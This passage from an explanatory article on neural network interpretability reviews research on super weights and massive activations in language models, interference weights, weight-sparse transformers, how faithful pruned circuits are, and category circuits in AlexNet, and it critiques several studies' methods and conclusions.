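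Another weakness of multiple-choice scores is that guessing earns points, so when pruned models score near chance, the ranking of pruning methods mostly reflects luck. In *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026), a rival method had the best average accuracy on Qwen3-14B at 90% and 99% sparsity, although the resulting models had infinite perplexity. At 50% sparsity, the same method scored 23.0% on MMLU, where guessing among the four options gives 25%.

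### What to report

Someone who claims that a score finds the important connections should report:

- what counts as a connection, and which examples the score and the test each used;
- the replacement value, the number of connections deleted at once, and whether the scores were recomputed;
- deletion curves from both ends of the ranking, before any retraining;
- several random controls with the same number of deletions in each layer, and the spread of their results;
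- a comparison with weight magnitude, or random controls matched for magnitude;
- if there was retraining, the results of the same retraining for every control;
- at least two outcome measures, including one that tests the ability directly, with chance levels and separate results for rare or hard cases.

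## Single weights that a language model cannot lose

Researchers can use a good score to remove half of a language model's weights with modest damage, but deleting one particular weight can wreck the model. Mengxia Yu and colleagues reported this in 2024 in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* and named such a weight a super weight. Llama-7B has one among its nearly 7 billion weights. To test whether size alone explained the effect, Yu's team also deleted the 7,000 other weights with the largest magnitudes, some larger than the super weight.

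| Change to Llama-7B | WikiText-2 perplexity | Average accuracy on seven tasks | Accuracy on LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.67 | 70.1% | 73.5% |
| Super weight deleted | 1,211 | 35.1% | 0.5% |
| 7,000 other large weights deleted | 6.08 | 69.2% | 69.9% |
| Super weight deleted, its main activation restored | 721 | 50.1% | 12.8% |

Guessing would average about 29% on these tasks, so the damaged model was not far above chance. It did worst on LAMBADA, where it had to produce a word instead of choosing between options. A ranking by magnitude would place the super weight near the top, but below some weights that hardly matter.

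### From one weight to the output

The super weight is in the third layer's down-projection, the last matrix of the MLP. It connects hidden unit 7003 to dimension 3968 of the stream. Each output of the matrix is a sum over hidden units,

y_j = Σ_k W_jk·x_k

where x_k is the activation of hidden unit k and W_jk is its weight to dimension j. Normally thousands of small products contribute to this sum. Suppose a typical activation is 0.1 and a typical weight is 0.02. Each of the 11,008 products is then about 0.002, and because their signs vary, they add up to something like 0.2. If one activation is 100 and its weight is 1, that product alone adds 100, so y_j ≈ W_jk·x_k.

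This is roughly what happens in Llama-7B. The gate and the up-projection together produce an unusually large hidden activation, and the super weight turns it into an enormous value in one dimension of the stream. Yu and colleagues call this value a super activation, though other researchers call such values massive activations. When Yu and colleagues deleted the super weight, the super activation shrank by 75%.

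Skip connections add each layer's output to the residual stream. They carry the super activation through the later layers at the same size and in the same place, regardless of the prompt.

Deleting the super weight makes the model give more probability to very common words and punctuation. Over 500 LAMBADA prompts, the deletion roughly doubled the probability of "the" and multiplied the probability of a full stop by five and of a comma by ten. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%. This doesn't prove that the super weight specifically suppresses common words, since a model that could no longer use the context would also give them more probability.

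Yu and colleagues then deleted the super weight but restored the super activation at the layer where it first appears. They calculated that this recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. That figure may be too high, because the repaired model's published scores on two of the seven tasks match the intact model's to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. On the other five tasks, the model regained only about 31% of the lost accuracy. Measured by loss on WikiText-2 instead of accuracy, the recovery was about 10%.

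Deleting W_jk changes output j on every token, but the super activation occurs on very few tokens. Restoring it therefore leaves many smaller errors in output j on the other tokens. If the restored value was exact, the remaining damage must come from these errors.

### Finding the weight from activation spikes

The mechanism also provides a way to find super weights, without labelled examples or gradients:

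1. Run the model on a single prompt and record the largest activation entering and leaving each down-projection.
2. Find a layer where both values spike.
3. Read off the two positions. The spike in the input identifies the hidden unit k, and the spike in the output identifies the dimension j, so the candidate is W_jk.
4. Delete this weight and repeat until the spikes have mostly gone.

Most of the models that Yu and colleagues searched have no more than three super weights, and the most they found was six, in Phi-3-mini. The chat version of Llama-2-7B and the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B have super weights at the same coordinates as the original models. Wanda should rank these weights very highly, because both the weights and their inputs are large.

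*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) tested whether the spikes change with the prompt by running OLMo-1B on 1,000 random passages from WikiText-2. Nine weight positions produced the largest spikes on every passage. The next most consistent position did so on 63% of them, and only 58 positions appeared in total. The spikes therefore come from the model rather than from particular texts. But a consistent spike doesn't prove that its weight is indispensable, and the deletion test on this model covered only two weights.

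### Deletion tests on ten models

Subramanian and colleagues deleted the super weights of five models, using the coordinates from the original work, and every model's perplexity rose enormously. ARC-Easy consists of four-option science questions, so guessing gets about 25% of them right.

| Model | Weights deleted | WikiText-2 perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
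| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

OLMo-7B kept most of its accuracy even though its perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold. The accuracy test only required it to rank four given answers, which a model can still do after it has lost the ability to write.

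Subramanian and colleagues deleted the two down-projection weights with the largest magnitudes in each of five more models. These were the Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B. In every model, perplexity changed by less than 0.2% and accuracy on ARC-Easy by less than half a percentage point. The largest weights in the Qwen model have a magnitude of about 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, where deleting two weights was catastrophic.

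Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the collapse does not occur in all language models. Their null results don't support this, because the researchers searched by magnitude, which is a poor way to find super weights. Deleting thousands of very large weights also did little to Llama-7B, which certainly has a super weight. To show that the five models have no super weights, someone would have to look for activation spikes, delete the weights responsible and find no serious damage.

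### Training the critical weights alone

Subramanian and colleagues tested whether training only the most important weights is an efficient way to adapt a model. They trained between 100 and 8,192 weights of OLMo-1B on ARC-Easy and froze the rest. Accuracy fell from 60.6% to about 25%, which is chance, however many weights they trained. Training the immediate neighbours of those weights as well, up to 36,864 weights in total, made no difference. The same experiments on OLMo-7B also ended at chance.

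When Subramanian and colleagues trained 4,096 random positions in the down-projections of OLMo-1B, excluding the selected ones, accuracy rose to 64.2%, so training few weights was not in itself the problem. They also applied LoRA to the down-projections, and accuracy reached 68.8%. LoRA is a common fine-tuning method that adds the product of two thin trained matrices to a frozen weight matrix, changing all its entries together.

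The random control was run only once, on one model, so its gain of 3.5 points may not be reliable. For LoRA on the attention matrices of OLMo-1B, the paper reports an accuracy of 66.9% in one experiment and an average of 62.9% over ten runs in another. But differences of this size can't explain the 38-point gap between the random and selected positions.

It is less clear what the selected positions were. In describing their methods, Subramanian and colleagues say they ranked weights by magnitude, but in discussing limitations they say they used the coordinates found from activation spikes. The original directory lists only two super weights for OLMo-1B, so most of the thousands of trained positions can't have come from it. The result may therefore apply to unusually large weights in general. A control with random weights of similar magnitude would help settle this.

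The cause of the collapse is also uncertain. Subramanian and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which large activations produce large gradients, which then produce large updates. But they used the optimizer AdamW, which divides each gradient by its recent typical size, and they argue elsewhere in their analysis that this holds back updates at super weights. A simpler possibility is that an update of ordinary size has a very large effect when the weight multiplies a huge activation.

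### Repairing the damage

A trained model can depend on a super weight even though other weights could learn to do the same job. In a small laptop test by a single author, deleting one super weight from OLMo-1B raised perplexity on a sample of WikiText-2 from 17.4 to 2,884. The author then froze the model and trained one new vector, added to the down-projection row that had contained the deleted weight. After 400 steps of training to match the intact model's predictions, perplexity fell to 25.2, which reversed about 93% of the increase in loss.

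The patch pointed in a very different direction from the original row, with a cosine similarity of 0.13, and was nearly three times as long, so it did not simply restore the old value. Keeping only its 16 largest entries made the model much worse, so the repair depended on many weights. This is plausible because the whole row feeds the same dimension of the residual stream, where other hidden units can supply the missing value and correct the smaller errors on other tokens. But this was one deletion in one small model, so it doesn't show that every super weight is as easy to replace.

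*Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (Zagitov, Miasnikov and colleagues, 2026) reports a different outcome in Llama-2-7B, where fine-tuning with LoRA brought the super weight back to within 0.0001 of its original value. Further training can therefore either recreate the old connection or build a substitute.

Zagitov and colleagues also approximated the matrix containing the super weight by keeping only its strongest independent directions, a common way to compress a model. They needed at least 1,500 of the 4,096 directions to recover the super weight. The approximation minimizes the sum of squared errors over the whole matrix, and one weight adds very little to that sum. If 45 million weights have a typical size of 0.02, a weight of 1 contributes about 1/18,000 of the sum of the squared weights. But recovering the super weight was not enough to recover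 the matrix's normal activations, and a layer without a super weight was about as hard to compress.

### Why the outliers form

Several research groups have traced massive activations back to the weights that produce them. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified a hidden unit in Llama-2-7B, number 7890, whose largest outgoing weights include one to dimension 2533. That weight has the same coordinates as the model's super weight. The researchers had set out to explain attention sinks, which are tokens, usually the first, that attract a large share of many heads' attention despite having little relevant meaning.

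Tokens in a language model can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so the first token attends only to itself. Every later token receives an average of information from several positions, which reduces the variance of its attention output. Li, Jiang and colleagues found that this difference triggers unit 7890. When they stopped a token in the middle of a text from attending to earlier tokens, it became an attention sink as well. Increasing the variance of a token's attention output had the same effect, but making the output larger did not.

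Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, describe how the MLP then amplifies the signal. For the tokens concerned, the gate passes its input almost unchanged, so each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of the same normalized vector h. In the units responsible for the spike, the two sets of weights point in nearly the same direction s. The output in an affected dimension is therefore approximately

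y_j ≈ λ_j·(s·h)²

where λ_j is a very large constant. Doubling the alignment with s quadruples the output, and most tokens hardly align with s at all. In each of the seven models tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first in a text. One or a few layers near the end of the network cancel the spike by adding a value of the opposite sign.

In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that the spike appears abruptly in one layer. In Qwen3-4B, the normalization before the MLP contributes to the spike by multiplying certain dimensions of the first token by unusually large gains. The super weight is therefore only one part of the mechanism, because it needs earlier weights to produce a large input for it to multiply.

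The reason training produces this arrangement is harder to explain. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to the softmax in attention, which forces each head's attention to add up to one. A head with nothing useful to add must still attend to some token, and attending to a sink token with a small value vector lets it add almost nothing. An and colleagues tested this by training five versions of GPT-2. Outliers formed in the standard model and in two versions with extra bias terms, but not in the two versions that could reduce a head's output directly.

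Removing the outliers also made magnitude pruning much less damaging. When An and colleagues deleted the smallest half of the weights, the standard GPT-2's perplexity rose from 27.2 to 7,236. In a version without the outliers, which used a learned scaling factor for attention, it rose only from 27.0 to 39.5.

Softmax can't be the whole explanation, because attention sinks can exist without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models that all used softmax attention but differed in their normalization. The largest activation was 3,818 in the standard model, 520 with an extra normalization step after each block, and 153 when a bounded function replaced normalization. Attention sinks remained common in all three, and the perplexities were 10.1, 9.8 and 10.0 respectively. A model can therefore predict text well without massive activations, although one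 that has learned to use them may collapse if they are removed.

*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) offers another explanation for massive activations, based on training. Attention sinks also concentrate gradients on the sink token. In a normalized network, a larger activation weakens the gradient that passes back through the normalization, so massive activations may limit these gradients. In support of this, a change to only the backward pass greatly reduced massive activations while the attention sinks remained.

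Later layers could in principle cancel a spike immediately. In *Which the Eye Fears*, Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026) argue that the spike survives because these layers barely read the affected dimensions, though they still write to them. Their score for this "read-blindness" is 0.5 when a matrix gives a dimension an average amount of squared weight, and approaches 1 as that amount falls to zero. For the matrices that produce attention values, the typical score in the most read-blind layer ranged from 0.70 to 0.78 across models. At a score of 0.75, a dimension still gets a third of the average squared weight, so these matrices are far from completely read-blind.

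During training, read-blindness appeared before the MLP's strong amplification, so Mukhopadhyay and colleagues doubt that amplification is the primary cause. Experiments by Sun, Canziani and colleagues partly support them. Models with no MLPs still developed activations of up to 637, so an MLP makes the spike larger but isn't necessary for one to form. When Mukhopadhyay and colleagues prevented the value matrices from becoming read-blind, the massive activations shrank but did not disappear, and other parts of the model became more read-blind instead. When the value matrices could still learn under this constraint, perplexity hardly changed, rising from 14.21 to 14.24.

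### Diffusion language models

The models discussed so far all write text from left to right. A diffusion language model instead starts from masked text and fills it in over several steps. In *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026) found an even more dominant outlier in one such model, LLaDA-8B. One dimension of its residual stream is extremely active on every token, not just the first, through the early and middle layers.

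Setting this dimension to zero reduced LLaDA-8B's accuracy on a small set of school mathematics problems from 83% to 0%. The model answered one question by repeating the word "buy". Removing the most active dimension of Llama-3.1-8B, which has a nearly identical architecture, reduced accuracy only from 83% to 79%. These experiments removed a whole dimension, which many weights write to and read from, so they don't show that LLaDA-8B has a super weight. They also don't show that Llama-3.1-8B has none, since its dimension was chosen by average activity over all tokens, which could easily miss a spike on one token.

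The evidence for such a dominant dimension comes from a single model. DREAM-7B, another diffusion model, doesn't have one, but its developers started from the weights of an ordinary language model. Conzelmann and colleagues trained a diffusion model with 160 million parameters from scratch and found no such outlier, possibly because the model was too small.

LLaDA-8B nevertheless withstood other kinds of damage unusually well. Storing its weights with only three bits each reduced its accuracy on the mathematics problems by 1.8%, compared with 64.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Apart from the dominant dimension, LLaDA-8B's early layers are highly redundant, and Conzelmann and colleagues could prune them more heavily than the later ones.

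## Reading learned structure from connections between features

A score can show that a connection matters, but understanding what the connection does requires knowing what the units at both ends respond to. In some image classifiers, researchers have interpreted connections between the network's own units. Where those units respond to too many unrelated things to interpret, researchers calculate connections between features or look for a different way to divide up the network.

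### Weights that people can read

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across the image, so the same weights apply at every position. Each kernel links one type of unit to another.

InceptionV1 has units that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each in a different orientation. Simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer connect to them through 5 × 5 kernels. When the early and late detectors have the same orientation, the kernel's large positive weights lie along a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. The later unit therefore responds to short pieces of curve arranged along a longer curve. When the detectors have opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative.

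In higher layers, the network detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads in separate pathways that inhibit each other. Later units respond to heads facing either way.

It is easy to see patterns in weights that don't explain what a network does, so Cammarata, Goh and colleagues tested their interpretation in *Curve Circuits* (2021). They set the weights of an artificial network by hand, using the algorithm they had inferred from InceptionV1. Its curve units responded to synthetic curves much as InceptionV1's did, over a range of radii and orientations. The algorithm is therefore enough to detect curves, although InceptionV1's detectors also have many smaller weights whose role nobody had worked out.

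InceptionV1 often splits a connection into two steps. In those cases, the readable weights in the published pictures are the product of the two sets of stored weights, ignoring a ReLU between them.

### One unit, several features

Many units are hard to interpret this way because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several different things. One unit in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected units have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

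Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, tested whether the different things a polysemantic unit responds to share a hidden property. They chose a unit in AlexNet, an older image classifier, that responds to terrier faces and to metal cylinders. They scored kernels by their effect on this unit and pruned the network twice, once to preserve its response to terriers and once to preserve its response to metal. As more kernels were removed, each pruned network kept the response it was meant to preserve after largely losing the other. The two sets of kernels overlapped in the first layer and diverged after it. When they instead split the same images at random into two mixed groups, the two sets of kernels were nearly identical. This unit therefore combines two mostly separate computations.

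Networks can also spread one feature over many units. InceptionV1 has a unit that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads the car feature over units that mostly detect dogs. This saves units, and it does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues call this superposition. More generally, the term means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space with 256 dimensions has room for only 256 perpendicular directions but a vast number of nearly perpendicular ones. Researchers look for these directions with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find curve detectors that filled gaps in InceptionV1's family of curve units, and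 to separate some polysemantic units into clearer features.

### Calculating a virtual weight

Finding the features doesn't remove the problem, because connections between them still pass through the same few dimensions. Suppose a stream with only two dimensions carries three features. The feature for French text writes (1, 0) to the stream, the one for computer code writes (0, 1), and the one for chemistry writes (0.6, 0.8). Three later units each read along one of these directions. The virtual weight from a feature to a unit is the dot product of the vector written and the vector read. From the chemistry feature to the unit that reads code, this is 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

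| | From French | From code | From chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the French reader | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| To the code reader | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| To the chemistry reader | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

Chemistry and code are unrelated, yet the link between them is almost as strong as the link between code and its own reader. Better directions would weaken the links between unrelated features but couldn't remove them all, because a 3×3 table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has rank 3, while a product of matrices that passes through two dimensions has rank at most 2.

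If n features have unit-length directions in d dimensions and their readers use the same directions, the average squared link between different features is at least (n − d) / (d·(n − 1)). For 4,096 features in 256 dimensions, a typical stray link is therefore at least 0.06, compared with 1 for a feature's link to its own reader. These stray links can add up because each feature has 4,095 of them.

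Stray links are sometimes harmless. Suppose each reader subtracts 0.8 from its input and then applies a ReLU. On a chemistry text, the chemistry reader outputs 0.2 and the others output zero, so the link of 0.8 to the code reader has no effect. But in a program with French comments, French and code are both active, so the chemistry reader receives 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 and outputs 0.6, three times its output on the chemistry text.

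An interference weight is a virtual weight that exists only because features share dimensions, and is irrelevant or harmful to the predictions. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied them in small networks where the researchers knew which weights should exist. One network had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then recover them. When the researchers trained it twice from different random starts, the useful weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in the two trained networks were unrelated.

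In that network the useful weights were also larger, so a threshold on size would have separated them from interference weights fairly well. A second network had to reproduce a more complicated pattern of links between 128 features in 16 dimensions. Its useful and interference weights overlapped in size. Olah, Turner and Conerly had seen the same overlap in a small language model, so they compared several other scores.

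### 331 million links in a tiny language model

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* looks for interference in a transformer trained on real text. The model has one layer, four attention heads, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters. It has no normalization layers, so Turner, Wu and Batson could write each linear path as a fixed product of matrices.

The hidden units of its MLP are polysemantic, so the researchers trained a transcoder, a substitute for the MLP that computes nearly the same output from 4,096 features, using only a few at a time. They add the transcoder's error back as a separate correction, so the expanded model gives the same output as the original. The expanded model's inputs are the 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, and writing out every link gives about 331 million virtual weights.

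| Type of link | Number (millions) |
|---|---|
| Current token or position to output token | 21.0 |
| Current token or position to feature | 21.0 |
| Feature to output token | 16.8 |
| Attended token or position, through a head, to output token | 83.9 |
| Attended token or position, through a head, to feature | 83.9 |
| Pairs of tokens or positions that set a head's attention | 104.9 |

Turner and colleagues score each link for effectiveness, the Fisher estimate of how far removing it would move the output probabilities, and for helpfulness, the average rise in loss on removal, which is negative for a harmful link. For a virtual weight w that leads directly to an output token, the formulas are

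effectiveness = ½·w²·mean of [s²·p·(1 − p)]

helpfulness = mean of [log(1 − p·(1 − e^(−s·w))) + (s·w if the output token is correct)]

where s is the activation of the source and p is the probability the model gives to the output token. For the cat-and-dog example, in which w and s were 1 and p was 0.5, the formulas give 0.125 and 0.120, the same values as before.

A link's effect can differ from its size because of the factor p·(1 − p). Suppose a link of 5 leads to a token that has a probability of 0.0001 and never comes next. The link's effectiveness is 0.00125 and its helpfulness is −0.0001, so the model would be very slightly better without it. A link of 2 to a token that has a probability of 0.3 and comes next 30% of the time has an effectiveness of 0.42 and a helpfulness of 0.30.

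Turner and colleagues found the large but harmful link from "IN" to "utions" while studying how the model completes ACETYLCHOLINE, where it must predict "E" after "IN". The current token, the attention heads and the MLP each contribute to the prediction, and the tokens they score highest are " Mrs", "ely" and "ATION" respectively. The model still predicts "E" because all three contributions give it a fairly high score.

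The link to "utions" is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective links from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, and the other top links also lead to plausible upper-case continuations.

Large links can be informative. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest links favour the East Asian full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. These links are very helpful. Its strongest negative links suppress tokens such as " European" and " fran", which also makes sense. Sorting the links by effectiveness instead of size hardly changes the list.

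Another feature responds mainly to the ends of French and other European words, yet its largest links promote Arabic letters. Sorting the links by effectiveness moves the Arabic letters down the list, but some harmful links remain among the effective ones.

The largest links to a feature can be misleading about what it responds to. For example, one feature responds to line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive links come from positions in the text, yet it depends little on position, because position also reaches it through the attention heads and the two contributions almost cancel, leaving a roughly constant amount. The most informative links are negative ones from spaces and other whitespace. The attention heads signal that the surrounding text is code, and the negative links stop the feature from responding to whitespace that isn't a line break.

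Across the whole model, effectiveness separates helpful links from harmful ones best at the top of the ranking. In a sample of 1,111 links, the most effective were all helpful, and the top link in each family was at least ten times as effective as any harmful link. Helpful and harmful links were mixed further down, and the least effective did almost nothing.

### A better basis instead of a better score

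Removing the least effective links raises the loss only slightly at first. Loss is measured in nats, units based on natural logarithms, and the original model's loss on the test text is 3.38.

| Links removed | Links left | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

Removing the smallest links instead does far more damage at every density. But even with effectiveness as the score, 50 million links are too many for anyone to read, and the model they describe has fewer than 3 million parameters. Cutting to 1% density, which leaves about as many links as the model has parameters, damages the model badly.

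To check how much a better score could gain, Turner and colleagues measured helpfulness directly for a random sample of 7,765 links, using a billion tokens. They found that 47.6% of the links were helpful on average. Many of these averages were too small to distinguish from zero, but the clearly helpful links still made up tens of percent of the sample. A perfect score that removed only useless and harmful links would therefore leave tens of millions. Removing links by effectiveness already gets down to a similar number before the loss rises much.

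This argument depends on how much of the model one wants to keep, since a rougher account would leave far fewer links to read. About 2.4% of the links account for 90% of the total helpfulness in the sample, while accounting for 99% takes 13.6% of them. Even 2.4% would be about 8 million links, nearly three times the number of parameters. These percentages also come from adding up the effects of deleting links one at a time, which ignores interactions between them.

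Turner and colleagues conclude that the problem is the basis, the set of units that the links connect. The same computation can need many links in one basis and few in another. Suppose each of 50 French word endings makes each of 50 French word beginnings more likely. Representing this takes 2,500 links between tokens, but only 100 if one unit stands for "French", with 50 links into it and 50 out of it.

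Finding such a basis is difficult, and a learned one can mislead. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests cross-layer transcoders, whose features write to several layers at once, on a small logical network with a known mechanism. These transcoders can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts, which gives the right output but a wrong account of how the network produced it.

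The network's own units may also be a better basis than their reputation suggests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, reports that MLP units are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and uses them to trace circuits. This doesn't contradict the results from the tiny transformer, because finding a sparse circuit for one task is much easier than finding a readable description of everything the model does.

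### Training networks with few connections

Another approach is to train a network to have few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

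They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct answer. A node is a single hidden unit, an attention channel, or a place where a module reads from or writes to the residual stream. They deleted nodes by replacing each one's activation with its mean. The circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model that performed equally well on ordinary text.

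The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 weights. In the first MLP, one unit detects any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes double from single by the sign of its activation. An attention head in a later layer uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string, where the model uses it.

A circuit for closing nested lists estimates how deeply they are nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this signal and make the model close too few brackets. The unpruned model did fail in this way, and so did dense models of similar ability. Because the researchers hadn't used long lists to find the circuit, this result is much better evidence than a neat diagram.

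*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the claim to single weights, reporting that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time, far more than in dense models. In a post on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao writes that if one treats the model's own units as the features, there are no interference weights to filter out. But the units aren't perfect features, since in the more complex tasks Gao and colleagues still found concepts spread over several nodes that also did other things.

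A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the best dense ones. They also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with maps called bridges that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar test on colons and line breaks had a weaker effect.

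### Small circuits can be wrong

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on short stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked interpretable. Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a sentence beginning with a male name and "when" after one beginning with a female name. The model had never learned this rule, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95% accuracy. The circuit for the real task, choosing "he" or "she", had about 10 nodes.

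Pruning can create a computation as well as reveal an existing one, because deleting many nodes changes the network, and searching for which nodes to delete is a kind of training.

Drori also found signs of this in circuits for real tasks. In one model, an attention head attended to the earlier name when the model predicted the pronoun, but in the pruned circuit it attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because the remaining nodes responded only to names. In another circuit, a node had a positive activation for male names in the full model but a negative activation for female names after pruning.

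The most damaging test used sentences with two names, in which the pronoun had to match the first. Drori pruned on sentences whose names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by using the second name and choosing the opposite gender. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it wasn't relying on that shortcut. But in many of the 77 successful pruning runs, the circuit gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero when the names had the same gender.

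Gao and colleagues replaced deleted activations with their mean, but Drori replaced them with zero because this gave smaller circuits. Using the mean might have been more faithful, but it gave circuits of about 100 nodes even for choosing a pronoun. Drori attributes the large circuits to the pruning method rather than to sparse training. Gao and colleagues had warned that replacing activations with their mean is an imperfect test.

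A comment on Drori's post, from a researcher who works on parameter decomposition, explains how the search can produce an unfaithful circuit. Suppose one node adds 3 to the score for a word and another subtracts 3. Deleting either one alone changes the prediction greatly, but deleting both changes nothing, so a search for small circuits will delete both. With thousands of nodes, the search can find combinations whose effects cancel in whatever way the task requires. The commenter proposes deleting random or deliberately awkward subsets of the supposedly unnecessary nodes, since a faithful circuit should still work whichever subset is deleted.

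### Category circuits in AlexNet

Pruning can also find circuits in ordinary image classifiers. Hamblin and colleagues scored each kernel by multiplying its activations by the gradient of one chosen unit. In four standard architectures, pruning by scores of this kind preserved the unit's activity better than pruning by magnitude. For one AlexNet unit, 13 of the 12,864 kernels leading to it were enough to keep its activations closely correlated with the originals. A diagram of the remaining kernels showed that the unit mostly detects a magenta dot, which was not obvious from a picture of its preferred input.

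In *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, Andrade and Konkle (2025) at Harvard extract one circuit for each of AlexNet's 1,000 categories. They score each connection by its contribution to a category's output and delete the lowest-scoring connections first. To check a circuit, they use it to compute that category's output and the full network to compute the other 999, with one adjustable constant to correct any overall shift. The circuits had an average sparsity of 45.3% and an average accuracy of 47.5%, compared with 52.3% for the full network.

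The circuits can be much smaller. In *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* (Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle, 2025), circuits needed a median of 5.0% of the connections to keep 85% of the original accuracy. *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits* (Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez, 2026) pruned positive and negative connections separately and chose how many to delete from each layer based on the damage the deletions did. With these changes, circuits containing 6% of the network were 2% more accurate than the full network.

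It makes sense to rank positive and negative connections separately, because pruning by a combined ranking could remove most of the inhibition and leave the excitation unbalanced. The two kinds can also differ in importance, as in the image networks studied in *Feature segregation by signed weights in artificial vision systems and biological models*, where removing a unit's positive inputs changed what it represented more than removing its negative ones.

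The surviving connections are distributed very unevenly. The 2026 circuits keep about 93% of the connections in the first layer but only 5.2% in the sixth, where the median connection belongs to just 3 of the 1,000 circuits. If the circuits had chosen their connections in that layer at random, almost every connection would belong to about 52 circuits. A minority of connections must therefore serve a great many categories. Many connections in later layers belong almost entirely to circuits for living things or almost entirely to circuits for inanimate ones.

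Drori's objection applies here too. Before the 2026 improvements, accuracy often rose during pruning, and it peaked at a median of 188% of the full network's accuracy with 13.3% of the connections left. A circuit that is more accurate than the network can't be a faithful copy of what the network does. Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle suggest that the full network needs inhibition to settle competition between categories. In that case, the deleted connections were part of how AlexNet classifies images, even though one category's output works better without them.

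### Decomposing the parameters

Parameter decomposition keeps the trained network but gives up the single weight as the unit of description. It treats all the parameters as one long vector and writes that vector as a sum of components, each of which should do one simple job. A small matrix shows why this might help:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Output 2 | 1 | 3 |

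The matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) outputs (4, 4) on the input (1, 1), and deleting any of its four weights changes the result. But the matrix is also the sum of two components, one full of 2s and the other with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The second component contributes nothing on the input (1, 1), so deleting it doesn't change the output. On the input (1, −1), the first component contributes nothing. Each of these inputs therefore uses all four weights but only one component.

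Attribution-based parameter decomposition, published in 2025, looks for simple components that add up to the network's original parameters, with only a few needed for any one input. For each input, it selects the components that seem most important and trains them to reproduce the network's output on their own. Every component is as large as the whole network, so the method needs a lot of memory.

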